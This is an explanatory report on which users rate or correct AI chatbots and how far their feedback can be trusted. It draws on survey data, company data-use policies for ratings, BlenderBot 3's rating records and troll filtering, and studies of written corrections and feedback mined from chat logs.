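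In Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), 83% of non-users gave lack of interest as a reason, 79% cited worry about how companies would use their personal information, and 76% cited distrust of the answers. Just over half (55%) said they didn't know how to use a chatbot, though only 29% called this a major reason. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year. These findings fit Zhou and colleagues' argument that the main obstacle is whether people find chatbots usable and relevant, and suggest that free access alone won't get most non-users to start.

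If 51% of American adults do not use chatbots and 79% of those non-users worry about their personal information, then about 40% of American adults avoid chatbots at least partly for this reason. Many of the people who worry most about privacy therefore give no feedback, whatever a chatbot company's rules on ratings are.

The people who remain aren't necessarily enthusiastic about AI. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots but also the most pessimistic about AI, with 48% expecting it to have a negative effect on society and 14% a positive one.

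None of these figures shows who rates responses, and a chatbot's raters can differ demographically from its users. If half of users are women, and 4% of men and 2% of women ever rate a response, two-thirds of the raters are men. OpenAI's demographic figures count users and messages, and it hasn't published the same breakdown for people who press the feedback buttons.

### What a rating allows a company to do

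A company may be able to train on a conversation even if the user rates nothing in it. King and colleagues found that all six developers they studied appear to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic used to train only on the chats of users who had turned a setting on, but from September 2025 it could train on users' chats unless they turned the setting off. Wheeler (2025) describes this change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, published by Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

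A rating has its own rules. On a personal Claude account, it works as follows, according to Anthropic:

1. After a thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years, including any style or preferences that the user had set. It doesn't store raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, but it does store text that the user copied from them into the chat.
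2. Besides removing the user's ID, Anthropic keeps the feedback separate from the user's other conversations.
3. Anthropic may then use the feedback to evaluate its services, carry out research, study user behaviour and train models, as far as the law permits.

The last step lets Anthropic train on a rated conversation, though Anthropic doesn't necessarily train on every one. Wheeler notes that even after people opt out of training, Anthropic may still process what they report through feedback features. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), a paper arguing that privacy research pays too little attention to how companies collect data, criticises Anthropic for offering no general opt-out for feedback already submitted.

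OpenAI has a similar rule, so the novelist couldn't rate ChatGPT without giving OpenAI some writing to use. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the training setting she would turn off, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. People who use ChatGPT without signing in can also turn it off, but only for the browser they are using.

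When a setting called Keep Activity is on, Google saves a user's chats with its Gemini chatbot and may train on them. When it is off, Google normally keeps new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them. But if the user submits feedback, Google collects it along with context that includes the user's chats from the last 24 hours, even those unrelated to the feedback, and any files in them, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Trained staff review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

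All three companies also have a private mode whose chats they don't use for training. Anthropic calls these incognito chats, while OpenAI and Google call them temporary chats. It is less clear whether rating a response overrides the private mode. Google describes its exception for feedback only in connection with Keep Activity, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI addresses the question in its training rules, so a cautious user could reasonably assume that a rating does override it.

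Accounts that an employer or school manages follow different rules. None of the three companies trains on these conversations by default, but they treat ratings differently:

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from a personal account after opting out of training | May allow training on the whole conversation | May allow training on the whole conversation | May allow training on the feedback and context, including the last 24 hours of chats |
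| Rating from a managed account | May allow training on the whole conversation | OpenAI's training rules don't explain the effect | Google doesn't use it to train the models behind its workplace AI features |
| Organisation's control over feedback or access | Owners can turn ratings off | API customers can choose whether to share feedback | Administrators can turn Gemini off |

In Claude, an employee's thumbs-down can make a work conversation available for training even if the employer never agreed to training in general. Owners of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can prevent this by using a setting called "Rate chats" to stop members from submitting ratings. According to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*, the setting covers the whole organisation, so one decision can stop thousands of employees from rating chats.

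Google uses ratings from workplace accounts to track satisfaction, fix bugs and improve safety features, and may keep them for up to 18 months. In programs such as Gmail and Docs, it receives the prompt and response only if the user ticks a box to share them. These ratings don't become training examples for the models behind a feature, but they can still influence the product, because Google may change a feature that many people dislike.

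Business customers who build products on OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for programmers, can choose to share feedback and other data. According to OpenAI, they can manage this for a single project or the whole organisation.

### How the rules could change who is heard

No public study has measured how these rules affect the mix of raters, so their effects can only be inferred. The effect of employers is the easiest to predict. Pew found that 38% of employed American adults use chatbots for work. A lawyer at a large firm that has turned off ratings in Claude can't tell Anthropic that a contract summary left out an important clause, while a self-employed lawyer with a personal account can. Hospitals, banks and law firms are plausibly more likely than other employers to restrict ratings, because they handle so much confidential material. If so, feedback on medical, financial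 and legal work will come disproportionately from freelancers, students and people who use personal accounts at work.

Professional work can still enter the data through personal accounts. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that people sent 716 million work-related messages a day from personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2025, or 27% of all messages on those accounts. Among users whose jobs the researchers could identify, the work-related share was 57% for people in computing and 40% for those in non-professional jobs. The data may lack work that people do only inside an employer's system, such as questions about internal documents.

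Paying $20 a month for a personal ChatGPT or Claude subscription doesn't change the default data settings, although joining an employer's managed account does. OpenAI shares data by default on its Free, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic applies the same consumer rules to Claude Free, Pro and Max. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* argues that high prices and geographic restrictions leave many people with only free versions, whose default settings are bad for privacy, but the argument about price is weaker for these two products. Subscribers may still leave more ratings than free users because they can send more messages.

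Concern for privacy could change whose feedback a company receives in two ways. When people opt out of training, the company can't learn from the rephrased requests or complaints in their ordinary conversations. They can still contribute ratings, but only by releasing the conversations they wanted to keep out of training. People who know this will probably rate less often. If so, ratings would come disproportionately from people who don't mind sharing conversations or don't realise they are doing so.

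The strength of this effect depends on whether worry about privacy changes what people do. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Although 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. If the worry doesn't stop people from sharing such information, it may not stop them from clicking thumbs up or thumbs down either.

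Participants in the same study each judged 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied in details such as who received the conversations and why. Participants found sharing more acceptable when they had consented and when the conversations were anonymous or contained no identifying information. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference. These results suggest that removing user IDs from ratings could reassure people if they knew about it, and that some would object to a button that releases a whole conversation without their realising it. But the questions were about sharing in general, and the study didn't measure whether anyone rated responses.

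Some evidence suggests that people find the privacy settings confusing. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) reports complaints that training is on by default and that the controls are hard to find. One user noticed that OpenAI had renamed its setting but that the guides to it had not been updated. People who write about privacy settings are probably more worried about them than most, so these complaints don't show how common the confusion is. There is even less direct evidence on how many people opt out. In a small study of students, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), two participants mentioned opting out of training and three mentioned using temporary chats.

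The rules may also affect which conversations people rate. A woman might give a thumbs-down to a bad packing list but leave an equally bad response about her miscarriage unrated, because the rating would let the company keep the whole conversation. She would count as a rater in the company's statistics and in a survey, but the company would get no feedback from her on the miscarriage response. If many people behave this way, ratings will be scarcest on medical, financial and family matters, where bad advice can do the most harm.

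A company could test much of this with data it already has. It could compare how often people rate responses before and after they opt out of training, and check whether users who have opted out avoid rating conversations on sensitive topics. Any differences might have other causes, since people who look for privacy settings may also be more experienced users. A better test would show a randomly chosen half of users a short explanation of what data a rating shares with the company, then compare how often the two halves rate responses.

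## Which users press the rating buttons, and how far to trust them

Researchers need a company's records to compare the people who rate responses with those who don't. Meta published a large set of these records from BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot it released in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. BlenderBot 3 wrote far worse than current models, but its rating buttons worked much like today's, and Meta's researchers checked how far they could rely on the ratings.

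### How people rated BlenderBot 3

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes the website at its launch. It was in English, and only American adults who accepted Meta's data-sharing terms could use it. The chat page had a box labelled "Share your anonymized conversation to help AI research", which was ticked by default. A banner said that the bot had flaws and that feedback could help improve it.

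Users could rate every message from the bot. A thumbs-up took one tap, but a thumbs-down started a longer process:

1. A menu opened with five possible reasons: the message was off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or bad in some other way.
2. Once the user had picked a reason, the bot apologised in its next message.
3. The bot sometimes also asked what it could have done better, and the user could reply in their own words.

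Giving a thumbs-down took more effort than giving a thumbs-up, and it changed the course of the conversation. Someone enjoying a chat might let a poor message pass to avoid the apology that followed a thumbs-down. Users still left about as many thumbs-downs as thumbs-ups, though they might have left more thumbs-downs if each had taken only one tap.

### Three response rates for one chatbot

Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months, in which the bot sent about 2.8 million messages. They found that 31% of users left at least one rating and that 19% of conversations contained one. Users rated under 5% of the bot's messages.

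These rates differ because they use different units. Suppose a bot's only user has four conversations, receives twelve messages in each, and rates one message in total. The response rate is then 100% of users, 25% of conversations and about 2% of messages. The user rate shows what share of people have any influence, and the message rate shows how much of the bot's behaviour anyone has judged. Neither shows how evenly people share that influence. The user rate, for example, counts someone who rates one message the same as someone who rates 500.

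The published totals do suggest that ratings came in bunches. The average conversation had about twelve messages from the bot. If users had rated 4% of messages at random, the share of twelve-message conversations with at least one rating would have been

1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 39%

The actual share was half that. Roughly 107,000 ratings came from about 43,000 conversations, an average of 2.5 each. Differences in conversation length could explain some of this clustering, since short conversations have few messages to rate. But some people probably rated repeatedly while most never did. Xu and colleagues don't report how many ratings each user left, so it is unclear whether a few hundred users left most of them.

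The 31% may also be higher than the rate among all visitors, because the analysis covers only conversations that people agreed to share. People who untick a box about helping research may be less inclined to rate messages.

### Response rates in newer products

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a chatbot that helps Google's programmers write code. They sampled 372 people who had each made more than ten requests between March and May 2025. These people rated about 200 turns (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). Even if each of those conversations came from a different person, no more than a third of the sample rated anything.

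Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to programmers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. This could help explain the contrast with BlenderBot 3. The programmers wanted working code, whereas BlenderBot 3's visitors had come to try out a chatbot and saw a banner about feedback. But the two products differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm this explanation.

Other recent rates are also in the low single digits. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed Asta, a pair of tools from the Allen Institute for AI that find scientific papers and write reports on them. Users rated fewer than 2% of reports. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that anonymous users of a public website voted on 690 of 27,587 AI-written comments on research papers, or 2.5%. One review can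 contain many comments, so the share of users who voted could be much higher. Meta AI users gave heart reactions to only about 0.1% of responses.

People give feedback far more often when asked. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), researchers asked participants in a trial of a genetics tool for feedback after each completed analysis and received 96 submissions for 111 conversations. Because one analysis could take several conversations, the researchers treat the resulting 86.5% response rate as a cautious minimum.

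| Product | People | Explicit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | US adults on a public website | 31% of users, 19% of conversations, under 5% of bot messages |
| Google's coding assistant, 2025 | 372 programmers at Google | 2% of conversations, 0.6% of turns |
| Asta, 2025 | Users of scientific research tools | Under 2% of reports |
| Paper-review website, 2026 | Anonymous visitors | 2.5% of comments |
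| Genetics tool, 2026 | Trial participants whom researchers asked for feedback | 96 submissions for 111 conversations |

A large number of ratings can still come from a very small share of responses. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 rated samples from Anthropic's Claude, of which 79.8% were positive, and described the raters as self-selected. Those samples would be about 5% of the responses users could have rated if there were eleven million, but less than 0.1% if there were a billion.

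### Ratings from hostile conversations

Some visitors to BlenderBot 3 tried to provoke it. The website had a safety classifier, a program that flags offensive or otherwise unsafe messages. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. This gave about 167,000 standard conversations and 60,000 adversarial ones.

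They acknowledge the threshold is fairly arbitrary. In a conversation of fewer than twenty messages, a single flagged message is enough to exceed it, and a sincere question about a racist word might trigger the classifier. A 1% threshold would have raised the adversarial share from 26% to 47%.

People in adversarial conversations rated about 3.1% of the bot's messages, compared with 5.0% in standard conversations. They gave a thumbs-up to 1.5% of messages, compared with 2.6%, and a thumbs-down to 1.6%, compared with 2.4%. The same pattern appeared when Xu and colleagues set the cutoff between the two groups at 2% or 1%. Adversarial conversations contained 29% of the bot's messages but only about a fifth of the ratings.

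How people heard about the website also seems to have affected how they behaved. Before the public launch, Meta attracted a small number of users with advertisements, and they were much less hostile than later visitors. After the press coverage, many conversations were about divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive. The early users also rated more often, rating about 7% of messages from the largest version of the bot. Meta changed other things in the meantime, so publicity may not be the cause, but the mix of people who rate a chatbot can plausibly change in a week even if the buttons stay the same.

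### How often paid workers agreed with users

Xu and colleagues checked the ratings against the crowdworkers' judgments. The table shows the share of messages that at least two of the three crowdworkers judged good.

| User's reaction to the message | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No rating | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |
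| Thumbs-down: nonsensical or incorrect | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |

A thumbs-up added little information, because crowdworkers already judged 82.5% of unrated messages good. A thumbs-down was more informative. Crowdworkers judged only about 49% of disliked messages good, on an average weighted by how often users chose each of the four reasons for a dislike.

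Crowdworkers disagreed with users on about half of all thumbs-downs, but the users weren't necessarily wrong. A fluent message about football can look fine to a stranger and still bore the person who received it. Someone who pressed "nonsensical or incorrect" may have known that a date was false when the crowdworkers didn't. Some users will also have been careless or mischievous, and the crowdworkers' check can't distinguish them from the knowledgeable ones.

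The result also depends on how researchers combine the crowdworkers' votes. In an earlier check of ratings from the visitors who came through advertisements, Shuster and colleagues counted a message as disliked if even one of three crowdworkers disliked it. Under this rule, crowdworkers agreed with 70% of thumbs-ups and 79% of thumbs-downs. Under the later majority rule, they agreed with about 90% of thumbs-ups and 51% of thumbs-downs. The samples were different, but the earlier rule would by itself lower agreement with thumbs-ups and raise agreement with thumbs-downs.

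Ratings from adversarial conversations were somewhat less reliable but still useful. In those conversations, the share of good messages was four percentage points higher among messages with a thumbs-up than among unrated ones, compared with seven points in standard conversations. Crowdworkers agreed with complaints about off-topic and nonsensical messages slightly more often in the adversarial group. Xu and colleagues infer that much of this feedback was genuine. Users who try to make a chatbot swear may still rate its nonsensical messages honestly.

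### Filtering out unreliable raters

Even a few dishonest raters can matter, because research has found that a single persistent user can shift a model trained on such votes. Meta's team therefore looked for unreliable people as well as unreliable ratings. Their filter worked as follows:

1. They trained a model on part of the users' ratings and had it predict the rest, repeating this until they had a prediction for every rating.
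2. For each user, they calculated how often the ratings disagreed with the predictions.
3. If the share of disagreements exceeded a threshold, they removed all of that user's ratings from the training data.

Shuster and colleagues judged each user as a whole because they found that people who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more. They also tested methods on an artificial dataset in which half the users were trolls. The trolls raised the trained model's error rate from 4% to 31%. The best method that evaluated each example separately reduced it to 19%, and one that also used the user's other examples reduced it to 12%. A perfect filter, given the trolls' identities, reduced it to 8%.

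When the dataset contained no trolls, however, the filtering method that had reached 12% raised the error rate from 4% to 5%, presumably because it threw away some honest people's labels.

The filter helped only slightly on BlenderBot 3's real ratings. Xu and colleagues trained several reward models to classify messages as good or bad. The model trained on unfiltered user ratings was right 80.7% of the time, and the one trained on filtered ratings was right 82.0% of the time. Training on crowdworkers' judgments alone gave 88.8%, and adding filtered user ratings raised this to 89.2%.

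User ratings were much less useful per item than judgments from paid crowdworkers in this test. A model trained on fewer than 2,000 crowdworker judgments reached 82.5%, slightly better than one trained on about 79,000 user ratings. Adding user ratings helped when crowdworker judgments were scarce but made almost no difference once the team had about 19,000 of them.

However, the test favoured the crowdworkers because the right answers were also crowdworkers' judgments. It included only messages on which all three had agreed, so it left out messages that divide people. Like Cai and Li's filter, this one could remove sincere users with unusual tastes, and the accuracy score might not show this.

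When retraining the full chatbot, the team also discarded good examples from users who had sent unsafe messages. This is a sensible precaution against people who coax a bot into bad behaviour and then praise it, but it could also have given users who swore at the bot in frustration less influence on what it learned to do well.

### What the retrained chatbot shows about ratings

The team retrained the chatbot in three rounds. In the first, it learned from its old messages, which the reward model and an updated safety classifier had labelled as good or bad. In later rounds, the retrained chatbot wrote new messages, which the team labelled and used in the same way.

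Crowdworkers judged 85.3% of the original chatbot's responses good. The share rose to 88.7% after the first round, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third. The responses were to a sample of 213 conversations that had been safe up to that point, so these figures are little evidence of how the chatbot handled hostile users.

The team also put the retrained version, BlenderBot 3x, on the public website. In 957 conversations with the two versions, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new version's messages, compared with 2.12% of the old one's. Thumbs-downs fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. This agrees with the crowdworkers' judgment, but the percentages are based on few ratings.

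It's unclear how much users' ratings contributed to the rise from 85.3% to 94.4%. The reward model was also trained on crowdworkers' judgments and separate datasets of unsafe messages, and the team added rules to catch repeated phrases and poor punctuation. The judges were crowdworkers too, so the chatbot had been trained partly on the preferences of people like them.

An experiment on a smaller version of the chatbot comes closer to isolating the ratings. The team scored each model by the share of its responses that their best reward model classified as good:

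- The original model scored 83.3%.
- Training directly on the messages that users had rated gave 85.1%, but the responses became less similar to ones that experts had approved.
- Training a reward model on user ratings alone, and using it to label unrated messages as well, gave 89.5%.
- Adding crowdworkers' judgments and safety data to the reward model gave 90.4%.

Most of the gain was therefore possible without crowdworkers' judgments in the labels, provided that a reward model extended the ratings to unrated messages. But the reward model that scored the results had itself learned from crowdworkers. The experiment also treated users as one group, so it is unclear whether the improvement would have been different in size or kind if other users had pressed the buttons.

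### What is known about the raters

Xu and colleagues don't report the age, gender or education of BlenderBot 3's raters. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of ChatGPT users, demographic groups gave each type of feedback at broadly similar rates, apart from the regional difference in written comments. Because of how the survey recruited people, this is weak evidence that raters resemble other users.

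Asta's records link ratings to users' behaviour rather than their demographics. Haddad and colleagues found that people who gave a thumbs-up on their first visit were likely to return, while those who took no action were the least likely to. The rating probably didn't cause the return, since someone who finds the tool useful has a reason to praise it and to come back. If other products show the same pattern, their positive ratings come disproportionately from people who stay, and companies get little feedback from people who try the product once and leave.

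Research on ordinary software gives some reason to expect cultural differences in feedback. *On the Automated Processing of User Feedback* (2024) cites a survey in which only some users gave feedback, and a finding that people from more collectivist cultures, and from cultures less comfortable with uncertainty, write longer feedback. If a company analyses comments by counting words or topics, these users could have a disproportionate influence on the results. The finding is about what people write, so it can't predict who presses the rating buttons.

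### Buttons, gestures and interruptions

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined the feedback features of 32 products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant. They worked with eBay, which employs some of them. Common problems were that the features were hard to find, used unclear terms and offered users little in return. The first problem fits Cooper and Zafiroglu's finding that some ChatGPT users didn't know about the buttons.

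Frik and colleagues also had 24 eBay specialists assess a selection of the products, and tested their own prototype on 13 American buyers and sellers. Tests this small are good at finding confusing labels, but they can't show whether a new design would get different people to leave ratings or just get more ratings from the same people.

Users can press a button for reasons its designers did not intend. The paper-review website had a "resolve" button for marking a comment as dealt with. Users pressed it on 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* suggests that they also used it to dismiss comments they disagreed with. They pressed it almost twice as often as they voted, perhaps because it helped them work through the list, while a vote mainly helped the developers.

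A hidden gesture is harder to discover than a button. In *FeedAIde* (2026), a test of a feedback tool for phone apps, people had to shake the phone to report a problem. Several testers wanted the feature to be more noticeable, even though they had come to try the tool, and the researchers concluded that a plain button might be more intuitive. In everyday use, a gesture would favour people who read instructions or explore menus and exclude some people who can't easily shake a phone.

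Prompts reach people who would never look for a button, but they also interrupt them. *Compass* (2026) tested notifications in a social media feed that asked people whether posts matched their stated preferences. The eight participants gave usable feedback on 33.7% of the notifications about posts where the system was uncertain of the match, and much less often where it was confident. They also rejected fewer notifications as the sessions went on. People may tolerate an interruption better when they can see why their answer is needed, though the eight volunteers were probably more patient than most people. Prompts do drive some people away, such as the user on OpenAI's forum who deletes the chat whenever ChatGPT shows two responses.

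A website's design can also affect how people behave before they rate anything. Xu and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot 3's presentation encouraged some of the hostility. They report that a friendly cartoon face helped keep conversations friendly, and that most players behaved well in an earlier Meta game that scored them for playing a character. If a company filters out hostile users, a design that makes fewer people hostile would let it keep more people's ratings.

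Prompts also make raters easier to study. When a user closes a prompt, the company knows that the user was asked and declined, so it can compare people who decline with people who answer.

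## Who writes corrections, and what ordinary replies reveal

A written correction is more useful to a developer than a thumbs-down because it contains at least part of a better response, but it is harder to write. The people who depend most on a chatbot's answer are often the least able to correct it. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to translate a letter to his landlord into German, and the translation cancels an appointment he wanted to postpone. To correct it, he has to notice the error, know the right word and explain the difference. A fluent German speaker could do this in seconds but would seldom need the translation. Someone who speaks no German will just send the letter.

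Corrections are also rarer than ratings: in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, far fewer people had written a comment than had used the thumbs.

### Early chatbots that asked for corrections

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding" chatbot for small talk that asked for a correction when the other person seemed unhappy. It worked as follows:

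1. A model estimated from the conversation how satisfied the person was, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. If the estimate was above 0.5, the person's own message became an example for the chatbot to imitate.
3. If the estimate was lower, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said instead. The answer became a training example of what a correction looks like.
4. The researchers periodically retrained the chatbot on both kinds of example.

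In a random sample of 200 answers, 53.0% were replies the chatbot could have used word for word. Another 24.5% contained a usable reply inside a longer sentence, 14.5% described what to say, and 8.0% offered several options. Each of the two kinds of training example improved the chatbot's conversation, and using both improved it most.

But small talk is unusually easy to correct, because almost anyone can think of a better answer to a question about favourite foods. The researchers also paid crowdworkers to have these conversations. The experiment shows that people can write usable corrections when a chatbot asks for them, but not how many ordinary users would write them.

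Meta compared several types of feedback three years later. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) had American crowdworkers do tasks, such as finding healthy recipes, with chatbots that could search the web. Workers marked each response as satisfactory or not. If it wasn't, they described the problem in their own words and chose whether the chatbot needed a better search query, better use of the search results or some other improvement. They then supplied that improvement by writing a query, selecting a passage or writing a better response.

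The table shows what share of responses workers judged good after the team trained two chatbots on different parts of this feedback.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written descriptions of the problem | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good-or-bad labels, with the best method tested | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better responses that workers wrote | 40.3% | 52.2% |
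| Multiple-choice diagnosis, with the improvement supplied | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Multiple-choice diagnosis and good-or-bad labels | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Every type of feedback helped, but written descriptions of the problem improved BlenderBot 2 slightly less than simple labels did, and SeeKeR much less. This may be because the team trained the chatbots to predict the workers' comments rather than act on them. The multiple-choice feedback was more useful, probably because it identified which part of the system had failed and came with a repair.

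Meta also used this feedback to train the largest version of BlenderBot 3, so paid workers' corrections influenced that chatbot before the public could rate it. The workers had to give feedback on every response as part of their job. Xu and colleagues warn that such detailed questions might drive ordinary users away, and suggest that lighter or more natural feedback would suit them better.

Newer models can use a written complaint directly. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in responses to difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics, and asked models to improve the responses. Without feedback, Qwen3-8B, a small model, fixed 49.2% of the errors. It fixed 59.5% when told only that the response was wrong, 65.9% when told what the problem was, and 80.8% when told how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash, a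 stronger model, improved less, from 86.3% without feedback to 95.6% with a full correction.

These figures give a rough idea of what a developer loses when a user can say only that something is wrong. But the feedback in this experiment came from an AI model that knew exactly where the error was, so real users' corrections would probably be less accurate.

### Four barriers to good feedback

*Feedback by Design*, a paper by researchers from Johns Hopkins University and Adobe presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human–computer interaction, examined what prevents users from explaining problems well. Of its 16 interviewees, 11 worked at large technology companies or academic institutions and used chatbots for complex tasks such as coding and research. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, mostly used chatbots for simpler tasks such as clothing recommendations and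 language learning.

The researchers analysed the interviews using four rules that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation: stay relevant, be truthful, be clear, and give the right amount of information. They looked for breaches by both the chatbot and the user, and grouped them into four barriers.

| Barrier | Chatbot's failure | User's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Loses track of the goal | Starts a new chat or does the task alone |
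| Verifiability | Makes claims without reliable support | Accepts them without checking |
| Communication | Doesn't ask what an unclear request means | Struggles to put the problem into words |
| Informativeness | Omits details or makes changes nobody asked for | Replies with little more than "try again" |

Poor replies from a chatbot and poor feedback from its user make each other worse. A programmer whose chatbot keeps changing the wrong part of a file may stop explaining and just repeat the request, which gives the chatbot even less information. Ten of the 16 interviewees complained of chatbots losing track of the context. Many restarted the conversation, tried a different chatbot or fixed the result themselves, in which case the developer never learns what was wrong.

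All five of the less experienced interviewees tended to give up, and four said they hadn't known they could give feedback. Not knowing this was also the most common obstacle among respondents to the 2023 survey who had never given feedback. The researchers derived the four barriers from their interviews with the 11 experienced users, and this obstacle isn't among them.

### Testing an interface for better feedback

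The team then built FeedbackGPT, an interface that resembles ChatGPT and runs on an unmodified OpenAI model, GPT-4o. Users could highlight part of a response and comment on it, undo a step, compare two responses side by side, or ask the model to explain how it had interpreted their feedback. They could save instructions to avoid retyping common requests. They could also get advice on an unclear message before sending it, or open a "huddle" to answer the model's questions about a vague complaint.

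Twenty people each completed two writing tasks, one in ChatGPT and one in FeedbackGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The tasks, such as a fellowship application, drew on participants' own experiences, so the chatbot couldn't finish them without their help. The researchers coded every message in which a participant judged, corrected or guided a response.

| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
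|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the user's goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
| Feedback that specified what to change | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Clearly worded feedback | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Average length of a feedback message | 242 characters | 585 characters |

The difference in clarity was not statistically significant (p = 0.463), but the other three differences were. Participants still wrote vague requests such as "Need one more version". FeedbackGPT also added highlighted passages to users' messages, which may account for some of the extra length if the researchers counted them.

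Better feedback didn't make participants noticeably happier with the result. On a five-point scale, they rated the output 3.91 with FeedbackGPT and 3.87 with ChatGPT, and their productivity 3.65 and 3.63. Nine of the 20 felt they still bore the burden of giving the right feedback. About half of the responses in both conditions had problems with verifiability, and users can't learn from a comment box which claims are false. The researchers didn't train a model on the feedback, so the experiment can't show whether the more detailed comments would have produced a better chatbot.

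### How far small studies generalise

Sixteen interviews can show that a difficulty exists but not how common it is, and they can easily miss some difficulties entirely. If a difficulty affects one user in twenty, there is a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) that none of 16 randomly chosen users would have it. These interviewees were not chosen randomly, and difficulties that mainly affect people outside technology companies and universities are more likely to have been missed.

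The FeedbackGPT test is stronger evidence about how its two interfaces compare. Each participant used both, so differences between people matter less, and 20 participants are enough to detect large effects. But the researchers recruited through technology companies and universities and admitted only fluent English speakers who were already familiar with chatbots. Thirteen of the 20 were men, and the median participant had a bachelor's degree and was between 25 and 34. The test therefore provides little evidence about people who have just started using chatbots, and none about people who don't use them.

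An interface like this could even widen the gap in influence between users. If the tools helped experienced people write twice as many detailed corrections while beginners ignored them, the average quality of feedback would rise, but a larger share of it would come from people who already had the most influence. To find out, a company would have to test the tools on both groups and compare how much each group's feedback changed.

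### How researchers find feedback in chat logs

People also correct chatbots without thinking of it as feedback. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a cover letter for a bakery job. It writes a full page that says she worked in a café for two years. She replies that the letter should be half as long and that she has never worked in a café. When a better version arrives, she thanks the chatbot and asks how to attach the letter to an email.

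The method of Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, could turn this exchange into training data:

1. GPT-4 checks each of her messages for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. Her complaint counts as a request for revision and a report of a factual error, and her thanks count as satisfaction.
2. GPT-4 summarises her wishes as a short letter that mentions only real experience.
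3. The original letter becomes the rejected response.
4. GPT-4 writes another letter to match the summary, and this becomes the preferred response.
5. The developer trains a model to favour the preferred response over the rejected one.

The woman doesn't have to press a button, but she never sees the letter that the developer treats as her preference. If she had deleted the sentence about the café herself and closed the window, the log would contain only her request and the response, with no complaint.

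Shi and colleagues applied the method to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from people who shared their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Most conversations contained only one request, so they had no later message to analyse. Among the 148,715 longer conversations, GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447. These add up to 12.8% of the longer conversations, counting any that contained both twice. *Feedback by Design* attributes a lower figure to the same study, 3.89% of 1.02 million conversations, which doesn't match the counts in the original paper. The final dataset contains 20,281 examples.

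The 12.8% is probably too low even by the study's own definition. When human experts labelled 50 conversations, they agreed with 83.3% of GPT-4's reports of dissatisfaction, but GPT-4 found only 48.4% of the messages they considered dissatisfied. The messages it missed plausibly include subtle or polite complaints.

A broader definition of feedback gives a far higher share. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30. They used the categories from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), which include rephrasing a request and asking for missing information. The sample is tiny, but it shows that much of what users type after a response could count as feedback.

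The people who press rating buttons may also influence what this method finds. Shi and colleagues adapted their 18 signs from a set that GPT-4 had derived, in earlier research, from conversations with thumb ratings. If people who rate responses express annoyance differently from people who don't, the detector may recognise the raters' complaints more easily than other people's.

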